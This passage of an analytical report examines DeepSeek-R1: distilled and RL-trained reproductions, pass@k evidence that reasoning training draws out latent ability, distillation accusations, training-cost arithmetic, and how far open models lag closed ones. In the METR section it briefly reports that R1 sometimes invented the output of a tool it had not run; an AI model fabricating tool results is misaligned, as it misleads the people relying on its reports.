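| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | No reasoning training | None | 26.7% |
| Sky-T1 | Distilled from QwQ | 17,000 | 43.3% |
| s1-32B | Distilled from Gemini | 1,000 | 56.7% |
| Bespoke-32B | Distilled from R1 | 17,000 | 63.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distilled from R1 | 800,000 | 72.6% |
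| DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning | Well over 800,000 | 79.8% |

s1 scored 56.7% on this version of the AIME, which is 17 of 30 problems. It solved 15 without help and the other two when the researchers stopped it from finishing and added the word "Wait", which made it keep reasoning. The paper's claim that s1 beat o1-preview by up to 27% refers to a relative gain on competition mathematics. On science questions, o1-preview scored 73.3% and s1 scored 59.6%.

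More importantly, none of the three cheap models reproduced what DeepSeek had done. Sky-T1, s1 and Bespoke-32B all learned from a model that could already reason, and all three scored well below R1. They are evidence that reasoning can be passed on cheaply, but they leave open whether a small team could have developed it without an existing reasoning model to learn from.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined several projects that had run reinforcement learning themselves and were public by April 2025. SimpleRL-Zoo applied GRPO to Qwen base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and to a small Llama model. It used public sets of school and competition problems and rewarded only correct answers. Two other models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, made particularly large gains on the AIME, of nearly 30% over the base model.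 So within three months of R1's release, outsiders had reproduced the R1-Zero stage on a smaller scale. They hadn't done so on a model close to the size of V3, which has about twenty times as many parameters as the largest of these models, and they hadn't matched R1's breadth.

These teams had less information than readers of the paper have now, because DeepSeek added most of the training settings and data counts for the peer-reviewed version, published in Nature in September 2025. The code DeepSeek released runs the model but doesn't train it.

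OpenAI's secrecy may still have delayed others by a few months. Muennighoff and colleagues list earlier attempts to copy o1 that used tree search or several models working together, and write that none had openly reproduced its clear gains from longer thinking. Moonshot similarly complained that earlier published work on reinforcement learning had "not produced competitive results". People had been trying complicated methods, but a fairly simple one worked. Once DeepSeek and Moonshot had both described it, OpenAI's secrecy no longer held others back.

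### Does the training add abilities or draw them out?

How easily others can copy reasoning also depends on where the ability comes from. If reinforcement learning creates it, the developer with the most computation for that stage should produce the best reasoning models. If the base model already has most of the ability, anyone with a good base model needs little more training to get a reasoning model.

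Yue and colleagues tested this with pass@k, which gives a model k attempts at a problem and counts the problem as solved if any attempt is right. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once at k = 256.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model solves problem A on 10% of attempts and problem B on 1%. Reinforcement learning raises A to 90% and lowers B to zero. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 5.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, where one success is enough, the base model nearly always solves A and usually solves B, for an average of 96%. The trained model solves only A, for an average of 50%. Training has made the model much more reliable on A, but it can now solve fewer problems.

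Yue and colleagues found roughly this pattern. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better with few attempts at each problem, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. This happened on mathematics, programming and problems with images. On one set of mathematics and science questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. On the AIME, the base model could also solve almost all the problems that the trained model could.

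Guessing doesn't seem to explain the base models' results. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so with enough attempts some guesses will be correct. Yue and colleagues therefore read the chains of thought behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On a set of simpler word problems, the base model had at least one valid chain for 24 of the 25 questions they checked. On the AIME it had one for five of six, leaving aside an ambiguous case. Those samples are small, but the programming tests, which are nearly impossible to pass by luck, showed the same pattern.

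The choice of algorithm made little difference. Yue and colleagues tested six, including GRPO and PPO, and compared each trained model's score with one attempt to the base model's score with 256 attempts. On problems like those used in training, the trained models scored between 42.6 and 43.9 points lower.

By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts tested. Training on a stronger model's outputs seems to have given it ways of solving problems that it wouldn't have learned by itself, which fits DeepSeek's own comparison.

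The s1 result is also easier to explain if the model already had the ability to reason. A thousand examples are too few to teach much mathematics, and Muennighoff and colleagues judged only 53.6% of the solutions in their training set to be correct. The model probably learned a way of working, in which it writes at length, checks its steps and backtracks. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes the result as evidence that reasoning ability is "latent in pretrained weights".

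There are good reasons to be cautious about this result. The largest base model that Yue and colleagues tested had 32 billion parameters, and they did not test R1-Zero against V3's base model. They left open whether much longer training would eventually take a model beyond what its base model can do. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can do this when it follows a planned order of problems, called a curriculum. Pass@256 also matters little to most users, because someone who doesn't know the answer can't pick the one correct attempt out of 256. A model that is usually right is far more useful to them than one that is occasionally right.

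DeepSeek's position is closer to Yue's than the argument might suggest. It calls R1-Zero's strategies novel, but concludes that base models already have "substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks". DeepSeek says that bringing out this potential takes hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough computation. It adds that V3's training text contained a good deal of worked reasoning.

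For models of early 2025, then, the evidence favours the view that reasoning training draws out abilities the base model already has rather than adding new ones. That makes OpenAI's secret method less valuable than it looked in September 2024. Secrecy protected only the last stage of training, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta already had the expensive ingredient, a strong base model.

### Did DeepSeek copy OpenAI?

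All of this assumes that DeepSeek found the method itself. In late January 2025, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models, but it didn't publish that evidence. OpenAI's terms of use forbid distilling its models to build competing products. During peer review for Nature, DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

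*DeepSeek-R1* does report a weaker connection. DeepSeek trained V3's base model on ordinary web pages and e-books, and some of the web pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers". DeepSeek acknowledges that V3 may have picked up knowledge from other companies' models this way, but denies deliberately adding such material in the last phase of pre-training.

DeepSeek gives July 2024 as the cutoff for V3's knowledge, two months before o1-preview was released. If that is right, the answers on those pages came from GPT-4o and its predecessors, which didn't reason at length. Training on them could have made V3 a better base model without teaching it to reason like o1.

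DeepSeek also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from August 2024, for about 10,000 steps. The base model came out before o1, so it couldn't have trained on o1's answers. After the training, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-following version. On the 2025 exam, which was written after the base model came out, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%. This shows that the method works without o1. But 22% is far below R1-Zero's 78%, and a result from a small Qwen model can't show where all of R1's training data came from. DeepSeek's statement about pre-training also doesn't cover the 200,000 general examples in stage 3, many of which came from V3's later training.

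OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, so copying it directly would have been difficult. The published recipe, Moonshot's similar result and the smaller reproductions make it plausible that DeepSeek didn't need o1's reasoning, but they don't rule out that DeepSeek used OpenAI's answers somewhere to save time.

If DeepSeek's account is true, secrecy failed because the method was easy enough to rediscover, and R1 would have arrived at about the same time even if OpenAI had hidden every answer o1 gave. If OpenAI's accusation is true, hiding the chain of thought wasn't enough, because competitors who buy access to a model can learn from its answers alone. DeepSeek's quick arrival would then be weaker evidence of how well followers can do on their own, since a company that relies on copying needs a leader to copy. No company can prevent the leak through web pages while its customers are free to post what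 a model writes, but that leak spreads general knowledge more than a method of reasoning.

In February 2026, OpenAI repeated its charge against DeepSeek in a memo to a US House committee, and Anthropic publicly accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using large numbers of fraudulent accounts to distil its Claude models. Both accusers compete with these companies and have a commercial interest in tighter rules. Even if the charges are accurate, they can't establish how DeepSeek trained R1 a year earlier. They are more relevant to whether Chinese companies could keep up afterwards without access to American models.

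Smaller developers no longer had any reason to break OpenAI's terms, because they could distil R1 instead. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that the s1 team soon did so, replacing the reasoning from Google's Gemini with reasoning from R1 in its next version, s1.1.

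## What did DeepSeek-R1 cost to train, and what does the figure leave out?

DeepSeek has published two cost figures, and people often confuse them. In December 2024 it reported that training V3, the general-purpose model whose base became R1, cost $5.576 million. In September 2025 it reported that turning that base model into R1 cost $294,000. Both figures cover only chip use in final training runs.

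When Nvidia's shares fell in January 2025, the only training cost figure available was for V3, but it became part of the story about R1. *DeepSeek made it even harder for US AI companies*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the version of the story that spread, in which a small Chinese company had "matched billion-dollar American models for mere millions".

### How DeepSeek calculated the two figures

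DeepSeek calculated the cost by multiplying the hours its chips ran by $2, the price it assumed for renting one Nvidia H800 for an hour. The H800 is a version of the H100 chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives enough detail to recalculate the figure. Each trillion tokens of training took 3.7 days on 2,048 chips, or about 180,000 chip-hours. The full 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took 2.664 million chip-hours over about 55 days. DeepSeek spent another 119,000 chip-hours training the model to handle longer texts, and only 5,000 training it to follow instructions.

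According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek used 512 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, and the same number for about 80 hours to train R1. Creating the training examples took 5,000 chip-hours.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: training on text | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: following instructions | 5,000 | $10,000 |
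| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero (512 × 198) | 101,376 | $202,752 |
| Creating training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 (512 × 80) | 40,960 | $81,920 |
| **R1 total** | **147,336** | **$294,672** |

DeepSeek rounds the R1 total to 147,000 chip-hours and $294,000. The supplement describes R1's 80 hours as "about 4 days", but four days is 96 hours, which would raise the total to about $311,000.

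V3 and R1 together come to about $5.87 million, and the reasoning stage is only 5% of that.

Press reports often got these numbers wrong. The supplement writes the chip count as 64*8, which HyperAI Super Neural's *DeepSeek‑R1 Costs $294K to Train, Hits Nature Cover* reported as 648 chips. Parameter's *DeepSeek claims AI model training cost just $294,000, far below US rivals* attributed the whole $294,000 to 512 chips running for 80 hours, which would have cost $82,000. It also compared the $294,000, which was only the last 5% of R1's training bill, with the entire cost of training OpenAI's foundational model, which Sam Altman had put at "much more" than $100 million. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprint of Nature's own news report, makes a fairer comparison because it adds the base model's cost of about $6 million before comparing the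 total with the tens of millions of dollars that rival models are thought to have cost.

### Are the figures believable?

In Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* (31 January 2025), Ege Erdil found no evidence that DeepSeek had hidden its real costs, as some people suspected it had. The computation needed to train a model depends mainly on how many parameters it uses per token and how many tokens it trains on. From DeepSeek's numbers, Erdil calculated that the chips ran at about 23% of their peak speed while training V3. That is unimpressive, so the reported chip-hours are, if anything, high for a model like V3. He was more puzzled that V3 had cost so much to train, and attributed this to its parameters being spread over many chips, which have to keep exchanging data.

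*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reaches a similar result with general formulas, which predict about 2.5 million chip-hours for a model of V3's design. DeepSeek reported 2.8 million.

These calculations show that the V3 figure is plausible, but they can't prove it. Dario Amodei, CEO of the American AI company Anthropic, accepted the figure at face value in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), though he pointed out that outsiders can verify V3's size but not the number of tokens DeepSeek trained it on.

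R1's cost was harder to estimate, because the January version of the paper gave no chip-hours and left out the batch size. Erdil filled the gap with settings from an earlier DeepSeek project and arrived at about $1 million for everything that came after V3. He warned that the batch size was his biggest source of uncertainty. The peer-reviewed paper later showed how far off it was:

| R1-Zero's training | Erdil's assumption | DeepSeek's later figure |
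|---|---|---|
| Steps | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Questions per step | 1,024 | 32 |
| Answers per question | 64 | 16 |
| Total answers | 524 million | 5.3 million |

Erdil assumed about 100 times too many answers, yet his final estimate was only about 3.4 times too high, probably because he also overestimated how efficiently the chips would work. He assumed they would be about as efficient as they had been on V3. With the right number of answers and his other assumptions unchanged, he would have estimated about $10,000 for R1-Zero, but DeepSeek reported about $202,000. So the chips probably did only a twentieth as much useful arithmetic per hour as he expected, or a tenth if the answers averaged 8,000 tokens instead of his 4,000. Reinforcement learning uses chips inefficiently because the model has to write its answers one token at a time.

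This makes $294,000 look believable too. It is well above what the bare arithmetic requires, so DeepSeek doesn't seem to have understated it.

### What the figures leave out

DeepSeek says in the V3 report that the $5.576 million excludes earlier research and small experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. It says less about what the R1 figure excludes. DeepSeek reports in the supplement that it tried the method on a 30-billion-parameter model using older A100 chips before training R1-Zero, but it doesn't give the cost of these trials. The cost table also has no entry for the failed attempts at tree search and step-by-step rewards, the long reinforcement learning run on Qwen2.5-32B, or the six distilled models.

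The V3 table also leaves out the cost of training an earlier model in the R1 series. V3 learned part of its reasoning from that model's outputs during its 5,000 chip-hours of instruction training.

Neither figure includes staff. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts DeepSeek's workforce at about 150 and mentions alleged salary offers of over $1.3 million for promising candidates. Even at an average of $100,000, 150 people would cost $15 million a year, more than twice as much as both training runs combined. Annotators and data also cost money.

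DeepSeek also had to have the chips before it could train anything, because it mostly runs its own data centres. The $2 hourly price reflects only a small share of what those chips cost, and it is an assumption. At prices between $1.50 and $3, V3 would have cost $4.2 million to $8.4 million, and R1 about $220,000 to $440,000.

Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimated DeepSeek's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion, and the cost of operating them at another $944 million. They believed the company had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100, the H800 and the weaker H20.

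This estimate has several problems as a measure of R1's cost. DeepSeek shares the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded it. It also uses them for research and to answer users' requests, and it can reuse them for later models. SemiAnalysis mostly states its conclusions as beliefs and refers readers to its own Accelerator Model for the details. Press reports of the estimate disagree on the total, which Deccan Herald's *How much did it cost to train DeepSeek* gives as $1.3 billion. Amodei, who took the figure of 50,000 chips from press reports and wasn't certain of it, valued the chips at about $1 billion.

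Patel and colleagues were also wrong about R1, if DeepSeek's later figures are accurate. They thought generating R1's training examples must have taken a great deal of computation, and argued that DeepSeek left compute out of the January paper because the amount would have shown that it had more chips than people thought. DeepSeek later reported that generating the examples took 5,000 chip-hours, about 3% of R1's total. That is reasonable, because the 800,000 examples average 5,355 tokens each, or about 4.3 billion in total, and V3 was trained on more than 3,000 times as many.

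A better way to estimate the missing research costs is to look at companies that have disclosed their spending. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) of Epoch AI used stock-market filings from two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, and an earlier estimate for OpenAI. They compared each company's spending on research and development compute with the estimated cost of its final training runs:

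| Company | Spending on research and development compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest of the companies' compute spending went to experiments, data generation and models they never released. If the final runs for V3 and R1 made up a similar share of DeepSeek's compute spending, the total would be between $26 million and $61 million. This is a very rough guess because it rests on figures from only three companies, with wide margins of error, and because the percentages cover all the models a company released in about a year, while V3 and R1 are only two of DeepSeek's models.

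The costs the figure leaves out matter less to a company that comes later. As Denain and Wu point out, a competitor that learns what works from the leaders can skip much of the experimenting.

### Amodei's argument that the cost was on trend

Amodei argued that V3's low cost was roughly what anyone following the industry should have expected, though many people took it as a sign that the economics of AI had suddenly changed.

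He guessed that the cost of training a model to a given standard was falling about fourfold a year. Older figures for image recognition, which Pilz and colleagues cited in 2023, imply a similar rate of 3.6-fold. Patel and colleagues also give a fourfold yearly fall, in the compute needed for the same capability.

Amodei compared V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that had finished training nine to twelve months earlier. If training costs fell fourfold per year, a model as good as Sonnet should have cost a quarter to a third as much by the end of 2024. He also thought V3 was somewhat worse than Sonnet, which would lower the expected cost by another factor of about two. V3 could therefore have cost about an eighth as much as Sonnet and still been on trend.

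The trend predicts that V3 would be eight times cheaper to train than Sonnet, which at V3's $5.6 million implies that Sonnet cost about $45 million. Amodei said only that Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's". If Sonnet had cost $30 million, V3 would be about five times cheaper and behind the trend, while at $60 million it would be nearly eleven times cheaper and ahead of it. Amodei's conclusion that V3 was "on-trend at best" therefore depends on a cost he didn't publish and on his own guess about how much better Sonnet was. He also had an interest in the answer, since he runs a competitor of DeepSeek.

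V3 looks more impressive beside Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that Llama took 30.84 million GPU hours to train on H100s and performed no better than V3, which took 2.788 million on H800s. The models were released five months apart, and a fourfold yearly fall would explain less than a twofold difference over that time, not an elevenfold one.

Most of the gap comes from the design of the two models. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, while V3 uses 37 billion, about an eleventh as many. V3 has many separate groups of parameters, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Others invented this design, known as a mixture of experts, but Amodei acknowledged that DeepSeek had pushed it further than anyone before.

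V3 was therefore far cheaper to train than the best-known open-weight model, but it may have been no cheaper than expected by the standards of the leading closed companies, which kept their methods and costs private. The comparison with the closed companies matters more for judging whether DeepSeek had overtaken the American leaders in efficiency. The evidence that it had is weak, and Erdil guessed that DeepSeek was still about six months behind them.

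Amodei did think one thing was new. For the first time, the company to demonstrate the expected fall in costs was Chinese.

### Did reasoning training stay cheap?

Discussing R1, Amodei separately argued that every company was spending very little on reinforcement learning for reasoning because it was so new, and that raising the budget from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains. In his view, several companies with a strong base model could therefore produce good reasoning models. He called this a "crossover point" and expected it to end quickly as companies raised spending to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions.

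DeepSeek's figure of $294,000, published eight months later, is within the range he gave. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* similarly attributes o1's gains over GPT-4o to a major innovation in training methods, not to much more training compute.

MiniMax, another Chinese company, later took the same step at a similar cost. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), it spent $530,000 to train its M1 model by reinforcement learning on 512 H800 chips for three weeks. That figure also excludes the cost of the base model, which MiniMax had already paid for.

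The leading companies' budgets did grow, apparently very fast. In 2025 the reasoning stage of a typical model was still under 1% of the size of the largest training runs, but it was growing about tenfold every three to five months, according to The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*. The numbers come from an Epoch AI analysis, *How far can reasoning models scale*, which was based on few disclosed figures and partly on Amodei's essay, so it is not a fully independent test of what he wrote.

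Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is better evidence. xAI said it used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, Stephanie Palazzolo reported in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier, posting record benchmark scores* (2025) adds that xAI used as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training, which it calls an industry first.

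Epoch AI's *Grok 4 training resources* puts the total cost of training Grok 4 at $490 million. If half of that went to reinforcement learning, xAI spent about $245 million on it, more than 800 times what DeepSeek reported for R1. Spending on reinforcement learning would then have reached the hundreds of millions within six months of Amodei's essay. But Epoch had to rely on vague public statements from xAI and an assumption about how much the company had increased its compute since Grok 3, so the real amount could be quite different.

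Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a consultancy's blog post, claims that leading laboratories now spend more on training after the base model than on the base model. Its clearest example is Composer 1.5, from the coding company Cursor, which says it used more compute on reinforcement learning than on pre-training the base model. One coding company's disclosure is weak evidence of what the leading laboratories spend.

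OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. However, its total spending on research and development compute was set to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably cost more to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. At both OpenAI and DeepSeek, a cheap final run can follow a very expensive research programme.

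There may also be a limit to how much more these budgets can grow. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale*, Ord used benchmark results from OpenAI's reasoning models to show that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute typically took 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. Companies could afford increases of that size when they started from almost nothing. Multiplying R1's budget by 10,000 would bring it to about $3 billion, and doing the same to Grok 4's would bring it to trillions.

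An Epoch AI reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, objects that Ord had little data and that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. It also points out that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly over time. If so, a model as good as R1 should keep getting cheaper to make, even as the best reasoning models get more expensive. MiniMax's $530,000 is consistent with this, though one model isn't enough to establish a trend.

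### What the figure supports

The $294,000 is compatible with Amodei's prediction of training costs over $100 billion, although ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* took it as proof that he was wrong. Amodei was predicting the cost of training future frontier models from scratch, while DeepSeek's figure covers only the last step in making a model that matched o1, which was already behind the frontier when DeepSeek published the figure. Amodei's essay explains that when training becomes more efficient, companies tend to spend the savings on a better model. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) likewise points out that American companies with hundreds of thousands of advanced chips can use DeepSeek's discoveries to train more powerful models.

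The figure does show that a company with a strong base model could turn it into a good reasoning model for a few hundred thousand dollars in early 2025. DeepSeek had published V3's base model, so other companies didn't need to spend $5.6 million training their own. They still needed engineers who could run reinforcement learning on 512 chips, and some money for runs that failed. Many companies and some universities could raise that much, but very few could pay to train a model like Grok 4.

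DeepSeek's total spending also affects how surprising its speed was. If costs fall fourfold a year, a rough formula based on Pilz and colleagues' 2023 model predicts that a company with a hundredth of the leader's budget, as in the popular story about DeepSeek, would be more than three years behind. Amodei guessed that the major American companies had only two to three times as many chips as DeepSeek. If chips are a fair measure of budgets, that implies a lag of six to nine and a half months, and he judged V3 to be close to American models that were seven to ten months older. R1 followed o1-preview by only four months, which is faster than the formula predicts, but the formula assumes that the leader has spent heavily on the capability, and no company had yet done that for reasoning.

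## Was the short delay behind OpenAI's o1 an exception or a trend?

R1 came out 130 days (about 4.3 months) after o1-preview. On several tests, it was the first open-weight model to match scores that o1-preview had been the first to reach. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate had suggested a wait of about a year. Estimates from 2025 and 2026 mostly put the best open models two to ten months behind the best closed ones, so R1's short delay was not an exception. It is less clear whether the gap has widened since, because the answer depends on which tests researchers use and how they measure the gap.

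### How to measure the lag

Researchers usually choose a test and mark off score levels, often five percentage points apart. They start a clock when the first closed model passes a level and stop it when the first open-weight model does. One model can stop several clocks, and they may show quite different times. These examples use the companies' own scores and release dates:

| Test and level | First closed model to pass | R1's score | Lag |
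|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, 70% | o1-preview, September 2024 | 71.5% | 4.3 months |
| AIME 2024, 75% | o1, December 2024 | 79.8% | Under seven weeks |
| GPQA Diamond, 75% | o1, December 2024 | 71.5% | Clock still running |

To see whether the lag is growing, researchers also have to give each measurement a date. The 4.3-month lag between o1-preview and R1 could be dated to September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, or to January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1.

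Dating each lag by the closed model's release will always make the gap seem to shrink towards the present, because it leaves out recent lags that are still open. In October 2026, for example, a researcher can measure the lag behind a closed model released that June only if an open model matched it within four months. Dating each lag by the open model's release avoids this problem, but it only shows how long ago closed models first reached the level that open models have just matched. Nobody can yet measure how long open models will take to match today's best closed models.

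In *How far behind are open models?*, posted on LessWrong in May 2026, Håvard Ihle and colleagues date lags by the open model, which can produce odd-looking results. A reader asked how Kimi K2.5, a Moonshot model from that January, could be ten months behind on one measurement. The reply was that Kimi as a whole was less than ten months behind, but it had closed a gap that had been open for about ten months.

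### Independent tests of R1

DeepSeek ran most of the tests in which R1 appeared to match o1. METR, an American non-profit that measures how well AI systems do long tasks on their own, tested R1 very differently. In METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025), published on 5 March, R1 attempted 76 tasks in areas such as software engineering, cyberattacks and AI research. It worked through a command line, with a limit of ten hours and 8 million tokens per attempt. METR had timed human experts on most of the tasks, and they took between five minutes and eight hours per task.

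METR then fitted a curve to R1's successes and failures and estimated that R1 had a 50% chance of completing a task that took a human expert 35 minutes. This was slightly better than o1-preview and much worse than the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The estimate for V3, which doesn't reason at length, was 33 minutes, so the training that made R1 so good at mathematics had added about two minutes.

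R1 did worse on six harder problems in AI research. With 16 hours per problem, it matched a human expert at the 28th percentile, and o1 did about as well with one hour.

R1 sometimes invented the output of a tool it hadn't run and was bad at fixing its own mistakes. METR suspected that some basic training for this kind of work would help a lot. The result may be a little low, because METR put only moderate effort into getting the best out of R1 and used a copy hosted by another company.

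METR concluded that open models were level with the best models of seven months earlier, but it measured that gap from the date of its report, six weeks after R1's release. Comparing R1 with o1-preview gives a lag of 4.3 months at R1's release. The short lag therefore also appears on METR's general tasks, but o1-preview was easy to match on them.

METR tested newer DeepSeek models in June 2025. According to an automated summary on the news site PulseAugur, METR found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable as the leading models of late 2024.

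The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its first evaluation of DeepSeek that September. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares R1, its May 2025 update R1-0528 and the later V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat V3.1, the strongest of the three DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more. CAISI also tested the models' safeguards and political slant.

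The announcement doesn't give the lag in months, and the comparison put R1 at a disadvantage because GPT-5 came out more than six months later. The Commerce Secretary's claim in the same announcement that "American AI dominates" goes well beyond what benchmark scores can show. Still, the results suggest that DeepSeek hadn't fully caught up by autumn 2025.

### Has the gap grown since R1?

Ihle and colleagues collected about 110 measurements from 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. The questions in a private benchmark are secret, so developers can't easily train on them. The gap was smallest around R1's release and then grew. By May 2026, it was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones.

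The gap's low point around R1 partly results from how the gap is measured. o1-preview had reached a new range of scores only 4.3 months earlier, so R1 couldn't close a longer gap than that at any of those scores. Any scores that R1 missed would enter the data only when a later open model reached them, and the gap recorded for them would be longer. This effect can't easily explain why the gap was still growing a year later. The public and private benchmarks, which have no tests in common, show much the same trend.

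One possible reason for the difference between public and private tests is that developers of open models train on material close to the public questions. They may also adjust their models until the public scores rise. The newsletter Interconnects AI suspects that leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than American ones do, because they want to look as if they are close behind, but says it is "incredibly naive" to attribute all their success to this.

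Hosting could make the gap on private tests look too large. People who run these tests often avoid sending their questions to a Chinese developer, and instead use a copy of the model hosted by another company that promises not to keep data. Some of these copies have bugs that quietly lower the scores. Two of the private tests may also favour closed models for other reasons. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems, and the puzzles in ARC-AGI pass through the servers of the developers of closed models during testing.

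The data have other weaknesses. Few benchmarks include every important model, so someone has to judge whether the first open model recorded at a level was really the first. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of these judgements, and researchers overruled it in some cases, always to include more data. The first model to reach a level has often had a lucky run, and a benchmark that tests more closed models than open ones gives closed models more chances of one. Even so, Ihle and colleagues think the gap is probably larger on real work than on private tests, because big closed companies have more customers and more varied data to learn from.

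Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a SemiAnalysis article from August. They divide the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each era. R1 started the reasoning era 12.1 points behind o1 on their combined score, and R1-0528 made up the difference in May 2025. They count this as 8.5 months, starting from o1-preview, but it would be less than six months starting from the full o1.

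Cloutier and colleagues give two results for the third era, in which models work as agents that use tools. Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2, from Z.ai, passed GPT-5.2 after six. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with every era. The first result fits that fairly well, but the second is a fall of less than a third, from 8.5 months to six. Three eras picked in hindsight are also a weak basis for a trend. Cloutier and colleagues admit, too, that they prefer Claude Fable 5 for their own daily work even though Kimi K3 scores higher on their tests.

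A personal web page from June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*, uses the combined index of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. On this index, open models' lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, then settled between two and three and a half months. R1 came out in January, 25 days after V3, and was around four months behind, so the lag at any single release is a poor guide to the trend.

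### Why Epoch's figures are lower

Epoch AI's later estimates are well below the one-year lag it estimated in 2024. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI found an average lag of 3.5 months for January 2023 to October 2025 (90% confidence interval: 1.1 to 5.3 months) and a lag of four months for January to May 2026.

Most of that period came before R1, so R1 can't fully explain the low average. On the index, Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from Llama's release until o1-mini came out in September 2024. Yet the 2024 estimate had put Llama 16 months behind GPT-4. Both descriptions are reasonable, because closed models had barely improved on GPT-4 in those 16 months. R1's four-month delay therefore looks dramatically shorter than Epoch's first estimate but fairly typical by its second.

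The 2026 method involves a similar choice. For each day, Epoch takes the best open model available and finds the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly ahead of it. The lag is the time since that date, so it starts when closed models move clearly past the open model's level, not when they first reach it.

The measured delay can depend heavily on the counting method. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 on the index, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Ihle and colleagues would count from GPT-5, which reached 150 more than eight months before Kimi did. Epoch's method is closer to counting from Gemini 3 Pro, which came out with a higher score than Kimi's only five months before Kimi's release.

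Epoch also treats two models as level if the difference between them could be due to chance. It says its estimate of a four-month lag would rise to six months if an open model had to score strictly higher than the closed one. Epoch adds that even this may be too low, since open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed companies don't always release their best models. All these lags are measured between release dates, so they can't show how far ahead a company is internally. Cloutier and colleagues point out that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release.

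### The lag in cyberattack skills

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in cyber skills to see how long defenders have to prepare. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) found that the best open model was GLM-5.2, released in June.

AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a weakness in a program. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI puts less weight on the simulated attacks because it has fewer of them, and because a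 model with the necessary hacking skill may still get stuck if it plans badly.

This gives a range of four to seven months, compared with the six to ten months AISI had measured for open models released between January and September 2025. So the gap narrowed in this field during a period when, according to Ihle and colleagues, it widened in general. AISI warns against applying its result to other skills.

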